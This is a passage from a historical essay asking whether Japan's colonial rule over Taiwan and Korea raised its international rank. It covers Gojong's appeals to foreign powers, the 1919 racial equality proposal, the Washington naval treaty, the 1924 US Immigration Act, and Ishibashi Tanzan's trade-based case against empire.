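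*Britain & Japan*, a collection of biographical portraits, says that Britain raised its Tokyo legation to an embassy after the alliance of 1902. That is true but misleading, since Hayashi was still a minister in August 1905. According to the same book, the British had considered Beijing a more important post than Tokyo in 1900, yet their mission there remained a legation when the one in Tokyo became an embassy. Embassy rank therefore did not simply reflect how much business Britain had in a country.

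### Korea's appeals

Gojong's best legal argument was in the 1882 treaty with the United States, in which each government promised to use its "good offices" to mediate a friendly settlement if another power treated the other unjustly. Scholars disagree about whether this created a real obligation, but it did not commit the Americans to fight. In the summer of 1905, Roosevelt mediated an end to the war between Japan and Russia, for which he later won the Nobel Peace Prize, but Washington turned away Syngman Rhee, a Korean envoy who wanted Korea to take part in the peace talks.

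On 16 October Gojong wrote directly to Roosevelt, using Chinese to evade Japanese surveillance, and gave the letter to Homer Hulbert, an American teacher in Seoul. Researchers found the original in the Library of Congress in April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gojong's 1905 letter to US president found after 121 years* (2026). Gojong argued that Japan had "assumed the position of an enlightened power" and could not break its word without losing its "moral prestige" among thoughtful people. He was appealing to the standard of civilization, which Japan claimed to have met, and he expected it to restrain Japan.

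The letter arrived too late. Morgan helped Hulbert send it in the American diplomatic pouch, then warned the State Department that an envoy was coming. Kim argues that officials deliberately put Hulbert off until Japan had told them of the protectorate. Hulbert delivered the letter on 25 November, the day Root announced the withdrawal of the legation, and Root refused to help.

Dennett thought it hard to fault Root's or Roosevelt's reasoning, given the facts they had. Kim answers that Morgan had described the police around the building in a dispatch of 21 November. That dispatch may not have reached Washington within four days if it went by sea. But Gojong also sent a telegram through Hulbert, which reached the State Department on 12 December. In it he said that Japan had extorted the treaty "at the point of the sword" and that he had never consented and never would. Root still did not change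 course, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

Gojong kept looking for other protectors. In a document from January 1906, which he gave to a British journalist, he offered to accept joint protection by several powers for up to five years, evidently thinking that several foreign supervisors would be less dangerous than one. That June he wrote to nine heads of state declaring the treaty void, but Hulbert, who was to deliver the letters, still had them years later.

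Gojong made his last appeal for foreign support in the summer of 1907, when he sent Yi Sang-seol, Yi Jun and Yi Wi-jong to the peace conference at The Hague. The conference's Russian president would not receive them without an invitation from the Dutch government, and the Dutch replied that Japan now handled Korea's foreign relations. Japan had a delegation at the conference, as it had at the first Hague conference in 1899, so it did not owe its seat to its control of Korea.

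The envoys did reach the newspapers, and an American magazine printed a speech by Yi Wi-jong. Yi Jun died in The Hague of causes that Kim calls unknown. In July, Japan used the mission as grounds to force Gojong to give up the throne to his son. On 24 July the two governments signed the *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1907* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1907), whose stated aim was to develop Korea's strength and promote its people's welfare. It required the resident-general's consent for new laws and senior appointments. Korea's army was disbanded within days, leaving the country without the "national strength" that was supposed to end the protectorate.

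Gojong overestimated the consequences Japan would face for making Korea a protectorate. Some newspapers and lawyers condemned the move, but the powers still opened embassies in Tokyo.

### Annexation and the third alliance

Russia and Japan made a further exchange in a secret convention six days after the agreement of July 1907. Russia promised not to obstruct the further development of Japan's relations with Korea, and Japan recognised Russia's special interests in Outer Mongolia. This put Mongolians in much the same position relative to Russia as Koreans were relative to Japan.

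Komura Jutaro, who had negotiated the Portsmouth treaty, returned as foreign minister in 1908, and his main assignment was to annex Korea, according to the Portsmouth Peace Treaty website. Japan's cabinet approved annexation in principle in July 1909. On 22 August 1910 Korea's prime minister, Yi Wan-yong, signed a treaty giving the Japanese emperor complete and permanent sovereignty over the country.

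Western governments were again mainly concerned about trade and the position of their own citizens. Japan promised to keep Korea's existing tariff for ten years. It also declared that Korea's treaties with foreign powers had ended, so Korea's unequal treaties with the West lasted until it ceased to be a state. The foreign consular courts in Korea ended with the treaties, and Western states accepted Japanese jurisdiction over their citizens there, as they had in Japan since 1899.

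Britain and Japan renewed their alliance on 13 July 1911, with Kato Takaaki signing as Japan's ambassador. The *Agreement of Alliance of 1911* (1911), in "The World and Japan" Database, no longer includes the articles on Korea and the Indian frontier, but Britain had not withdrawn its concession on Korea. Korea was now Japanese territory, and the treaty obliged each ally to defend the other's "territorial rights" in East Asia and India.

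The new treaty, signed less than a year after Japan annexed Korea, was less useful to Japan than the old one. Under Article 4, neither ally had to fight a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty, and Britain was then negotiating one with the United States. Ayako Hotta-Lister, in the papers by Nish and colleagues, calls this the weakest of the three alliances. Britain also trusted Japan less than before. Hotta-Lister writes that Britain wanted security for its Pacific dominions, possibly against Japan itself, while Japan feared being isolated against the United States.

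### Whether taking Korea raised Japan's rank

If Japan gained rank by taking Korea, foreign governments should have raised Japan's rank as its control grew, and mentioned Korea when doing so. The annexation, which turned a protectorate into a colony, should have raised it further. If victory over Russia mattered more, governments should have conceded Korea to Japan and raised Japan's rank soon after the battles of 1905, citing the war for both decisions, and the annexation should have added little.

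The embassies alone are not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Britain appointed its ambassador in the same month that Japan imposed the protectorate, and the United States appointed its own a few months later. Korea could therefore have earned Japan the promotion, even though the powers had consented to Japanese control before they raised Japan's rank.

Taiwan is better evidence, because Japan ruled it for ten years without any great power opening an embassy in Tokyo, but Britain opened one within six months of Japan's naval victory at Tsushima. Russia also exchanged ambassadors with Japan, though it had fought to keep Japan from dominating Korea and had little reason to reward Japan for doing so. The annexation of Korea in 1910 brought no comparable rise in diplomatic rank. Japan recovered its tariff autonomy the following year, but on a timetable set in 1894, and its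 alliance with Britain weakened.

Statements from 1905 also point to the war. Taft called Japanese control of Korea the logical result of the war, and Katsura called a settlement there its "logical consequence". Neither man described ruling Korea as a condition for other countries to treat Japan as an equal.

Military victory seems to have brought Japan both higher rank and the freedom to act in Korea, rather than Japan using its rank to take Korea. Japan's diplomats were still ministers, not ambassadors, when Britain gave way on Korea, and its soldiers had occupied the country since 1904. The other powers' consent still mattered, because without it Japan might have had to withdraw, as it had from Liaodong in 1895. By 1905 Japan had an ally and had beaten Russia, the nearest of the three powers that had forced it out of Liaodong.

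Japan's wish to dominate Korea contributed to its rise by helping to lead it into war with Russia. If Japan had been willing to leave Korea to Russia, it might not have fought in 1904, and so might not have won the victory that impressed the other powers. But most of the recognition came before Japan had governed Korea for long.

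## The limits of Japan's equality, 1895–1924

Japan had ruled Taiwan since 1895 and had annexed Korea in 1910, but in 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants, as it had long barred Chinese ones. Ruling other Asians had not persuaded American lawmakers to class the Japanese with Europeans. The argument that empire never won Japan full equality rests mainly on this exclusion.

Three earlier setbacks support this claim. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan give back land it had won from China. In 1919 Japan failed to get a statement of equality into the League of Nations Covenant. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22 it accepted a smaller navy than Britain's or America's, and its alliance with Britain ended. But in the same period Japan sat among the five leading powers at the Paris Peace Conference and gained a permanent seat on the League's Council, so it matters what other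 governments refused each time, and why.

### The return of Liaodong

On 23 April 1895, six days after China ceded the Liaodong Peninsula to Japan, the Russian, German and French ministers in Tokyo advised Japan to give it up. They argued that Japanese possession of the peninsula would threaten Beijing and make Korea's independence an illusion. The advice was polite, but Russia had warships nearby and Japan had no ally, so Japan gave way within two weeks.

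In 1898 Russia leased Port Arthur, on the same peninsula, and Germany and France took leases elsewhere on the Chinese coast around the same time. Many Japanese believed the three powers had simply denied Japan what they wanted for themselves.

European states had also done this to one another. In 1878 Britain and Austria-Hungary made Russia give up much of what it had just won from the Ottoman Empire, though Russia could at least defend its claims at a congress in Berlin. The three powers also let Japan keep Taiwan. They objected to where Japan's new territory lay, not to an Asian state having colonies. Japan's isolation explains the episode better than its race does.

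The effect in Japan was still large. After the victory over China, the journalist Tokutomi Soho had written proudly that the Japanese were now "known by the world". *Unravelling military aggression* (Hagström, 2024) cites historians who connect the shock and resentment that followed the intervention with Japan's rearmament and its war with Russia in 1904. Ian Nish calls that war one of revenge, but revenge cannot have been the only motive, since Ito Hirobumi had gone to St Petersburg in 1901 to look for a deal.

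### A seat among the five at Paris

Japan entered the First World War on Britain's side in August 1914 and soon occupied Germany's holdings in Shandong, in north-eastern China, and its Pacific islands north of the equator. In February 1917 Britain agreed to support Japan's claims to these territories at the peace conference, in return for Japan's support for British claims to the German islands south of the equator. France, Italy and Russia gave Japan similar assurances. Naoko Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, quotes the reasoning in a British memorandum that Japan would not leave Shandong unless someone forced it out, so Britain might as well agree.

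A speaker in an interview published by the Carnegie Council (2019) attributes Japan's place in the "Big Five" to its part in occupying these German territories. This lends some support to the idea that conquest brought rank. But Japan took the territories as one of the Allies, and its share in their victory could explain its place in the five without the territories. Japan's membership of the five led to its permanent seat on the League Council. Because the United States never joined the League, Japan began as one of four permanent members.

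Japan's rank was less secure inside the conference. At first a Council of Ten, with two members from each of the five powers, led the work. From 24 March 1919 the leaders of Britain, France, Italy and the United States met as a Council of Four and refused Japan's repeated requests to join. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, explained that they were studying "purely European questions", although the four included the American president, Woodrow Wilson.

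The exclusion had causes other than race. Shimazu reports a feeling among the Western powers that Japan, which had not fought on the western front, should have no say in European matters. A Japanese official, Nagaoka Harukazu, thought his delegation had made itself easy to forget by staying silent in the Council of Ten. Japanese military representatives in Paris told Tokyo that Japan was not really one of the great powers. Kato Takaaki, who had signed the 1911 treaties with Britain and now led an opposition party, said Japan had taken part in form only.

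### The vote on racial equality

Japan's delegates, Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, made their proposal in the commission drafting the League's covenant, which Wilson chaired. On 13 February they asked the commission to add racial equality to an article on religious freedom, but it refused. They spent the next two months looking for wording that the British Empire and the United States would accept.

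By 11 April Japan's delegates had dropped the word "race" and were asking only for the preamble to endorse the principle of "equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". A preamble states aims without imposing specific duties. The amendment also called for "just" rather than equal treatment of individuals.

Seventeen of the commission's nineteen members were present. Eleven of them, a majority, voted for the amendment: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. Wilson did not call for votes against, so nobody formally recorded the positions of the other six, who came from the British Empire, the United States, Portugal, Poland and Romania.

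Wilson then ruled that the amendment had failed because the commission's decisions had to be unanimous and there was strong opposition. Makino and the French delegates questioned this, since the commission had chosen the League's seat by majority vote. Shimazu concludes that Wilson was entitled as chairman to insist on unanimity. But doing so allowed the United States to defeat the amendment without voting against it.

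### Who opposed the amendment, and why

The most determined opponent was William Hughes, the prime minister of Australia. His country kept out non-white immigrants, and he thought any mention of equality would open that policy to challenge. Canada's prime minister, Robert Borden, found a compromise that every other dominion leader accepted, but Hughes stormed out of the meeting. He threatened to make an inflammatory speech to the full conference and to refuse to sign the covenant. "I think he is mad!" Louis Botha, the South African prime minister, told Makino privately. Hughes was also preparing for an election at home, where his stand was popular.

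The British government treated immigration as the dominions' own business and would not overrule him. Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for Britain on 11 April, argued that the Japanese words were either too vague to have any effect or strong enough to let the League interfere in its members' domestic affairs. Vittorio Orlando of Italy answered that this might be a reason to reject a binding article, but Japan was asking only for a principle in the preamble. He said that now that the question had been raised, rejecting the principle would do more harm than adopting it.

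Cecil's fear about immigration had some basis. At the end of March, Jan Smuts of South Africa told the Japanese delegates that Hughes might accept a text naming immigration and naturalisation as domestic matters. They refused because they wanted to be able to raise Japan's immigration dispute with the United States in the League. Hughes took the refusal as proof of a hidden motive.

Shimazu argues that Wilson cared above all about creating the League and thought he needed British support for it. He could keep that support by disappointing Japan, and he gave up little by doing so. American hostility to Japanese immigration, especially on the West Coast, worried Wilson's adviser Edward House, but in her account it did not decide the matter for Wilson.

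Some American and Chinese delegates suspected that Japan had invented the proposal to trade it for Shandong. Shimazu rejects this because Japan already had the secret promises of 1917. But the proposal's defeat did strengthen Japan's bargaining position. According to the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, Makino delicately made clear on 26 April that Japan could not accept rebuffs over both equality and Shandong. Makino made only a mild protest at the full conference on 28 April, and two days later the Council of Four awarded Japan Germany's rights in Shandong.

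The leading powers found it easier to give Japan rights over part of China than to endorse the equality of nations in a preamble. As before, they would bargain over other people's territory but not over equality for Japanese people.

### Racial equality and rule over Korea

Critics in 1919 saw a contradiction in Japan's request, because Japan ruled Korea and denied Koreans equality with Japanese. Koreans had begun mass demonstrations for independence on 1 March, between the commission's two refusals.

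The proposal's wording shows how the Japanese government could hold both positions. A version that Makino and Chinda showed House in March promised equal and just treatment to "alien nationals" of the League's member states. This would have covered a Japanese farmer in California but not a Korean in Seoul, who was now a subject of the Japanese emperor rather than a foreigner and had no member state of his own to complain for him.

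Shimazu finds no discussion of racial equality as a universal principle in the official Japanese record. The government wanted to protect itself in a League that white powers would dominate, settle its immigration disputes, and help the prime minister, Hara Takashi, persuade sceptics at home to accept the League. Japan continued to discriminate against Koreans and Chinese. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, supported the amendment on 11 April even though he was opposing Japan over Shandong.

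People outside Japan had hoped it would help end racial oppression, and Muminov (2022), in *Japan's Empire and the Crushed Hopes of the "Colored Races" of the World*, writes of Japan's "broken promise" to do so. On Shimazu's evidence, the government had not meant to promise that much in Paris. It wanted to move the Japanese up the racial hierarchy, and it could try to do that without freeing anyone below them.

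### The naval ratio and the end of the alliance

At the Washington Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed limits on battleships that would leave Japan with 60 per cent of the American total. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent, because they assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defending one. The American fleet would be about 43 per cent larger than Japan's under the 70 per cent ratio, too small to attack safely, but about 67 per cent larger under the 60 per cent ratio.

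Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, a naval adviser to the delegation, called the proposal outrageous. The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, conceded that this was a proper view if only naval defence was considered. But he thought good relations with Britain and America, and a better international position, were worth more to Japan than the extra ships. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, therefore describes Japan as accepting the lower ratio partly to gain status. Japan also needed foreign loans, and it could not easily have outbuilt the United States.

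The treaty of February 1922 was unequal, but it placed Japan above some of the white powers. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped the Americans from building new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which made the ratio less dangerous to Japan. The Japanese delegates reported that the Americans had been surprisingly friendly and careful not to hurt their feelings.

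The loss of the alliance is harder to count as a trade. The Anglo-Japanese alliance ended when a new treaty took effect, in which Britain, Japan, the United States and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis, but not to defend one another. Race may have played a part, since American distrust of Japan was partly racial and Britain wanted American goodwill. But Russia and Germany, the enemies that had made the alliance useful to Britain, were no longer a threat in East Asia. Hughes, who had done most to defeat the equality clause and refused to admit Japanese settlers, was among those who wanted to keep the alliance.

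According to Shogo Suzuki, Japanese leaders in the 1870s saw expansion in Asia as a way to look civilized. By 1922, Japan's conquests had become a diplomatic burden. Its delegates went to the Washington conference hoping to "wipe out the stigma of a militaristic and aggressive nation", and Japan improved its reputation by agreeing during the conference to return one of its gains, Shandong, to China.

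### The Immigration Act of 1924

Since 1908 an informal "Gentlemen's Agreement" had let Japan limit its own emigration to the United States. In return, the American government agreed not to exclude the Japanese by law, which it had done to the Chinese since 1882. The arrangement spared Japan an open insult while keeping most Japanese labourers out.

In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that Japanese immigrants could not become American citizens. Congress used that ruling to exclude them in the Immigration Act of 1924, which barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship. The Act gave European countries quotas, with deliberately small ones for southern and eastern Europe. An ordinary quota would have admitted at most a few hundred Japanese a year, so Congress could have kept almost all of them out without singling them out by race.

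Protests broke out across Japan, but the government responded with restraint. Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister that June, thought formal protests would not change American minds and would only inflame opinion in both countries. Japan kept its embassies and its seat on the League Council.

Of the four setbacks, the Act is the best evidence of the limits of what empire could do for Japan. Liaodong and the naval ratio were strategic contests with stronger rivals, which many countries would have lost. The Act applied to Japanese people because of their ancestry, which no victory or colony could change. The refusal in 1919 was similar, since it came from governments that wanted to remain free to exclude people by race.

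### Denied status and the expansion of the 1930s

Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria in September 1931. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League in March 1933 and started a full-scale war against China in 1937. Several scholars connect this expansion with the earlier refusals, though their claims differ.

Shimazu's claim is mostly about the League. She argues that the defeat of 1919 exposed Japanese doubts about an international society that Britain and America seemed to control. The cooperative diplomacy of the 1920s then depended on a small group of internationalists in government rather than on a national consensus. That helps explain why Japan left the League, but not why the army attacked Manchuria.

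The political scientist Ayşe Zarakol argues in *After Defeat* that the established powers stigmatised some states as inferior outsiders, and that these states became unusually concerned with status and shaped their foreign policies accordingly. This could explain why a ban that affected so few emigrants caused so much anger in Japan. Her detailed study of Japan, however, covers the years after the Second World War, so applying her argument to the 1930s extends it. Stuenkel (2015), reviewing her book in *How the East Learned to Live with the West*, also points out how hard it is to prove that status is a government's main motive.

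In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Steven Ward distinguishes between a state that wants a larger share under the existing rules, as Japan did when it claimed Shandong, and one that rejects the rules. Ward thinks a state begins to reject the rules outright when its people come to believe that others will never grant it the status it deserves. He calls this condition "status immobility".

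The belief affects policy through domestic politics. Each refusal makes it harder for moderate leaders to defend cooperation and easier for hardliners to call the whole order unjust. Moderates may change their minds, give way to the hardliners to stay in office, or lose office to them. In Japan's case, Ward points to racial discrimination as the barrier that seemed permanent.

Reviewers of Ward's book in an *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019) mostly admire the argument, but Kanti Bajpai questions the evidence. A claim about anger needs good records of what people felt and said, and Bajpai counted fewer than twenty primary sources across all of Ward's cases. Ward also accepts that security and material interests probably mattered, and cannot say how much of the outcome each cause explains.

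Oh objects that if racial insult had turned Japan against the international order, it should have done so soon after 1919 or 1924. Instead Japan signed the Washington naval treaty, attended another naval conference at Geneva in 1927 and accepted new limits at London in 1930. Oh argues that most civilian and naval leaders still thought it worth giving up some military strength for a place beside the Western powers, which also set Japan above the rest of Asia. That consensus broke down only when the depression of the early 1930s discredited those leaders and their policies.

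Ward could reply that resentment built up slowly and that the depression gave hardliners the chance to use it. This is plausible, but it would mean that resentment over status gave hardliners an argument that prevailed because of the depression.

The army was also responsible for much of Japan's later expansion. In September 1931, officers in Manchuria blew up a short stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began the occupation without the cabinet's approval. Their force had grown out of the garrison that guarded the lease and railway Japan took from Russia in 1905. Japan's earlier expansion had therefore put the soldiers in place to begin the next one, regardless of how other governments viewed Japan's rank.

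Louise Young's *When Fascism Met Empire* (2017) places Japan's expansion in the history of fascism. Her account includes militarism, fear of communism and a police state that pursued communists and labour activists in Japan and communist nationalists in the colonies. Germany and Italy also turned to conquest in the 1930s, although no immigration law had barred Germans or Italians as a race. So racial exclusion was not necessary for such a turn, even if it made one more likely in Japan.

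Humiliation does not always lead to aggression. Hagström compares Japan in 1868–1912 with Japan in 1950–71, leaving out the 1930s. He argues that people who think of their country as a great power combine pride in its greatness with exaggerated shame about its weakness, and can feel insulted whatever others intend. He thinks shame and a sense of insult helped to make war with China possible in 1894, while the decision to fight Russia ten years later owed more to inflated pride. Japan suffered a far worse defeat in 1945, but calls for revenge did not dominate afterwards. He attributes this partly to Japanese critics who expressed remorse and questioned the wish to be a great power at all. American troops and a new constitution also constrained post-war governments. His evidence for the earlier period comes from English-language material and relies heavily on two writers, Fukuzawa and Tokutomi.

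If Hagström is right, accepting the racial equality clause in 1919 might not have satisfied Japanese nationalists for long. In 1934, when Japan was demanding a navy as large as America's, its ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the naval ratio came from resentment of the Immigration Act. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen". Matsudaira may have been sincere, but he had himself negotiated the naval compromise of 1930, six years after the Act. The worst of the depression and the army's conquest of Manchuria came between that compromise and his complaint.

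## Whether Japan could have risen without colonies

The claim that Japan became a great power only by ruling its neighbours implies that it could not have done so any other way, and dates alone cannot settle that. Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan before Japan had Taiwan, but this does not show how Japan would have fared if it had left Taiwan to China and Korea to the Koreans. At the time, some Japanese generals and ministers thought the country would never be safe unless it controlled events in Korea, while a few writers thought it would be safer, richer and better respected without colonies.

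### Yamagata's line of interest

In March 1890 Yamagata Aritomo, a general who was then prime minister, circulated a memorandum on foreign policy to his ministers. He wrote that every country has a "line of sovereignty" around its own territory and a "line of interest" around neighbouring areas whose condition closely affects its safety, and that it must defend both to stay independent. He identified Korea as the focus of Japan's line of interest and said Japan should stop any harmful action by another power within that line, by force if necessary.

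This was a change of strategy. In the 1870s Yamagata had planned to stop invaders at the coast and had asked for gun batteries at Tokyo Bay and the main straits. Muranaka (2004) connects the shift from this defensive strategy to an offensive one with China's intervention in Korea in 1882 and with two railways. The line across Canada, completed in 1885, could bring British troops to East Asia in about 25 days instead of more than 40. Russia was planning a line across Siberia to Vladivostok. Yamagata expected Britain and Russia to fight over India, and thought Russia would then seize Korea to give its fleet a better base.

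Muranaka calculates that a warship making 17 knots from Busan, in southern Korea, would reach the Japanese island of Tsushima in about two hours, while Japanese ships would need about five hours from Shimonoseki or six and a half from Sasebo. An enemy holding Busan could therefore get there first.

Experts who took the threat to Japan seriously disagreed about whether it had to fight for Korea. Yamagata took his two lines from Lorenz von Stein, a professor in Vienna he had consulted in 1889, but Stein had advised Japan not to occupy Korea. He thought a neutral Korea would meet all of Japan's needs, and that Japan should fight anyone who violated Korea's neutrality. Two Japanese generals, Miura Goro and Soga Sukenori, wanted to defend only the home islands.

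The historian Mark Peattie makes the broadest claim that Japan took colonies for security. In a passage quoted in *Places, Images, Times & Transformations*, he writes that "no colonial empire of modern times was as clearly shaped by strategic considerations". European governments had often acquired colonies after traders, missionaries or soldiers acted without orders. Peattie argues that Japan's central government decided each time to use force to take territory of immediate strategic value, with the "possible exception of Taiwan".

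The memorandum of 1890 supports him. Yamagata wrote it for colleagues, not foreign readers, and he reasoned about armies and borders rather than Japan's reputation. But he was also arguing for military spending, and he took that case to Japan's first parliament the same year. Muranaka suspects that some of Yamagata's earlier warnings about Russia served mainly to show that Japan needed more arms.

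If Japan expanded for security and gained recognition only as a by-product, that counts against Shogo Suzuki's view that it expanded partly to look civilized. But it doesn't show that Japan could have risen without expanding, because Japan might have gone into Korea purely out of fear and still have needed the resulting victories to become a great power.

Yamagata's reasoning also set no limit on expansion. Once Japan annexed Korea, its line of sovereignty ran along the Manchurian border, and Manchuria became the neighbouring area whose condition affected Japan's safety.

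### Mixed motives, and the decision to take Taiwan

Japan had commercial as well as strategic motives. In 1895 a Japanese foreign ministry official argued that Japan should use the opportunity to expand its commercial privileges in China, which could become a great market for its manufactures. The historian Peter Duus found that until 1905 big business leaders and the government had much the same view of expansion and of Asia's economic promise. This agreement does not show that businessmen were pushing ministers into war. Moreover, the official wanted access to Chinese customers, which Japan could have had without governing them.

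Hilary Conroy, in *The Japanese Seizure of Korea* (1960), denied that Japanese leaders had followed a long-standing plot to annex Korea. He thought they mainly wanted security and that business interests mattered little. Duus later gave more weight to the Japanese traders and settlers in Korea, whose presence gave the government new interests to protect. Both accounts allow for Japan's motives changing as it became more involved.

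The career of Katsura Taro, the prime minister who annexed Korea, shows that these motives are hard to separate even in one person. Lone (1989) describes a general who helped build the modern army, governed Taiwan and developed a school to train administrators and businessmen for work overseas.

Historians also disagree about whether Ito Hirobumi, who imposed the protectorate, wanted to annex Korea. Kubo, in *Ito Hirobumi and Meiji Japan's Policy toward Korea*, reports a view in Japan that Ito did not want annexation and that his assassination hastened it. But the cabinet had approved annexation in principle in July 1909, three months before a Korean nationalist shot him. Kubo adds that the system Ito built as resident-general made annexation easier, whatever he had intended.

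Taiwan fits the security argument least well, because Japan went to war in 1894 over Korea. A book review in The Japan Times says that Japan did not become a colonial power "by design" and that its leaders asked for Taiwan only after early victories had made them more confident. Japan had already sent troops to the island in 1874, and one of its diplomats had proposed occupying it in 1884, but taking it was not the government's aim when the war began.

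In December 1894 Ito, then prime minister, argued against marching on Beijing because it might bring down the Chinese government and lead the Western powers to intervene. He proposed attacking the naval base at Weihaiwei and occupying Taiwan instead, partly because more and more people in Japan were demanding the island. The foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, recalled that the navy wanted Taiwan while the army cared more about the Liaodong Peninsula. Japanese troops landed in the Pescadores, between Taiwan and the mainland, in late March 1895, after peace talks had begun. The armistice signed a week later did not cover Taiwan or the Pescadores.

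It is easy to imagine Japan without Taiwan, because its leaders could have ended the war with China without asking for the island. Korea is much harder to leave out, since Japan fought both China and Russia largely over it.

### The Japanese opponents of empire

Kotoku Shusui, a socialist journalist, published *Imperialism* in 1901, the year before the British alliance. The book attacked the belief that war advances a nation. Some writers credited war with producing better weapons. Kotoku replied that peacetime science deserved more of the credit, and asked how better weapons would raise the people's knowledge or morality even if those writers were right. He called militarism no fit means to improve society or "to raise the level of civilization". Kotoku was disputing what civilization consisted of. Even if he was right about that, foreign governments might still have respected Japan for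 its army.

Uchimura Kanzo, a Christian writer, defended the war with China as just in 1894 but came to regret it and opposed the war with Russia. In a 1911 lecture he offered Denmark as a model. After losing two duchies to Prussia and Austria in 1864, the Danes had planted trees on the heaths of Jutland and made poor land productive. His example showed that a small country could prosper after losing territory, but nobody counted Denmark as a great power. Furukawa (2001), in a paper on Ishibashi Tanzan's thought, places Kotoku and Uchimura in two of the three currents of "small Japan" thinking before 1945. The third came from the economic magazine *Toyo Keizai Shimpo*, whose arguments bear more directly on whether Japan needed colonies.

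In a study of the magazine during Japan's wars of 1931–45, Matsumoto (1986) writes that it had criticised the government's imperialist policies since its foundation in 1895. Ishibashi, who later edited it, recalled that by 1925 there was hardly a well-known business leader who had not read it from the start. If he was roughly right, influential people knew the case against colonies. It persuaded few of them. In 1912 Ishibashi complained that every party was imperialist and wished for one that was not.

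*Releasing Overseas Territories Increases the Status of Japan in the International World* (Suzumura, Yoo and colleagues, 2011) summarises two long editorials from 1913 in which Miura Tetsutaro set out the magazine's position. Miura argued that holding Manchuria would cost more than it brought in and would give the Western powers an excuse to carve up China, leaving Japan less safe. He also argued that it would endanger the alliance with Britain, without which Japan would need a navy to match Britain's and an army to match Russia's, and could afford neither. He wanted Japan to concentrate on industry, reform and individual freedom at home.

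### Ishibashi's sum

Ishibashi joined the magazine's publisher in 1911 and served briefly as prime minister in 1956–57. In the summer of 1921, with the Washington Conference approaching, he called on Japan to give up Manchuria, free Korea and Taiwan, and abandon its special privileges in China. His best-known article, "The Illusion of a Greater Japan", compared Japan's trade with three countries it did not rule to its trade with its colonies, including Kwantung, the territory around Port Arthur that it had taken over from Russia in 1905.

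| Partner | Trade with Japan in 1920, exports plus imports (million yen) |
|---|---|
| Korea | 312.5 |
| Taiwan | 292.9 |
| Kwantung | 310.5 |
| **All three territories** | **915.9** |
| United States | 1,438.2 |
| India | 587.2 |
| Britain | 330.0 |
| **All three countries** | **2,355.4** |

The United States alone traded 522 million yen more with Japan than the three territories did together. No single territory matched even distant Britain. Japan's combined trade with the United States, India and Britain was about 2.6 times its trade with the three territories (Suzumura and colleagues give 2.7, slightly more than the figures support). Ishibashi concluded that if Japan cared about economic independence, America, India and Britain were the countries it could not do without. *Japan*, a directory entry from the early 1920s, gives the same totals for those three countries and for Kwantung.

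The comparison is sound, but it makes the colonies look less important than they were. When trade with Korea and Taiwan is added to the foreign trade recorded in the directory, the total is about 4,890 million yen, and the three territories account for nearly 19 per cent of it. The year was also unusual. According to the directory, growth in 1920 came more from rising prices than from rising quantities, and Japan's exports fell by 36 per cent the next year. Trade ties between Japan and its colonies grew closer over the following two decades, so Ishibashi's figures were a poor guide to what the empire would later be worth.

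In another respect, Ishibashi's calculation overstated the empire's value, because it counted all trade with Korea and Taiwan as though Japan would lose it by leaving. Independent Koreans would still have had rice to sell and cloth to buy. To measure what ruling the colonies was worth, he would have had to estimate how much of the trade depended on Japanese rule and subtract the cost of governing and defending them. He did not do this, but it would probably have helped his case.

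He also answered other arguments for colonies. He pointed out that the three territories did not supply enough iron, coal, oil or cotton to make Japan self-sufficient. Some people wanted room for Japan's growing population, but between 1905 and 1918 it had grown by about 9.5 million, while only some 800,000 Japanese had moved to the colonies. To those who thought Japan needed more land to develop, he replied that it was short of capital. He compared capital to rice cakes and land to the boxes for carrying them, and wrote that a neighbour would gladly lend boxes to anyone with plenty of cakes. He proposed moving half of the 800 million yen spent each year on the army and navy to peaceful industry.

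Usui's essay on Ishibashi's collected articles describes how Ishibashi answered two likely objections. The first was that Japan needed its outer territories for defence. Ishibashi answered that Japan was likely to have to fight in those very places. The second was that Japan alone should not have to give up land while the Western powers kept theirs. He replied that people who argued this way were too attached to small gains to see how to win larger ones.

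The larger gains Ishibashi had in mind were in Japan's standing among nations. He argued that if Japan freed Korea and Taiwan, colonised peoples elsewhere would demand the same, and Britain and America could not refuse without losing their moral position. Japan would then have the support of much of the world. Suzumura and colleagues stress that he argued from national interest, not from pacifism or humanitarian feeling. He accepted that Japan might one day lead the colonised peoples in a war against powers that refused to let them go.

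His claim about standing is harder to check than his figures. He was not surprised that Japan's racial equality proposal failed in 1919, since Japan did not practise equality in its own colonies. But the proposal's most determined opponent, William Hughes of Australia, was defending his country's immigration policy, and there is little reason to think a free Korea would have changed his mind.

Masuda's *Tanzan Ishibashi* lists two further warnings that look better in hindsight. Ishibashi expected colonies to isolate Japan and bring it into conflict with the United States, and he thought nationalism would eventually make the colonies' independence unavoidable. Both had happened by 1945, although Japan's later conquests in China did more to cause the conflict than its rule of Taiwan or Korea.

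By 1921 Japan had already won its wars and gained embassies, tariff autonomy and a permanent seat on the League's Council. Ishibashi argued that it could give up its colonies and be better off, but this doesn't show that it could have reached that position without them. Even then, a government would have struggled to follow his advice. Masuda writes in another article that the public thought of Manchuria as sacred ground, bought with two billion yen and 100,000 lives.

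### Whether someone else would have taken Korea

Defenders of Japanese policy could reply that Korea was too weak to stay independent in a world of empires. If Japan had not taken it, they could argue, another power would have, and Japan would have had a Russian or British base within a few hours' sail of its coast.

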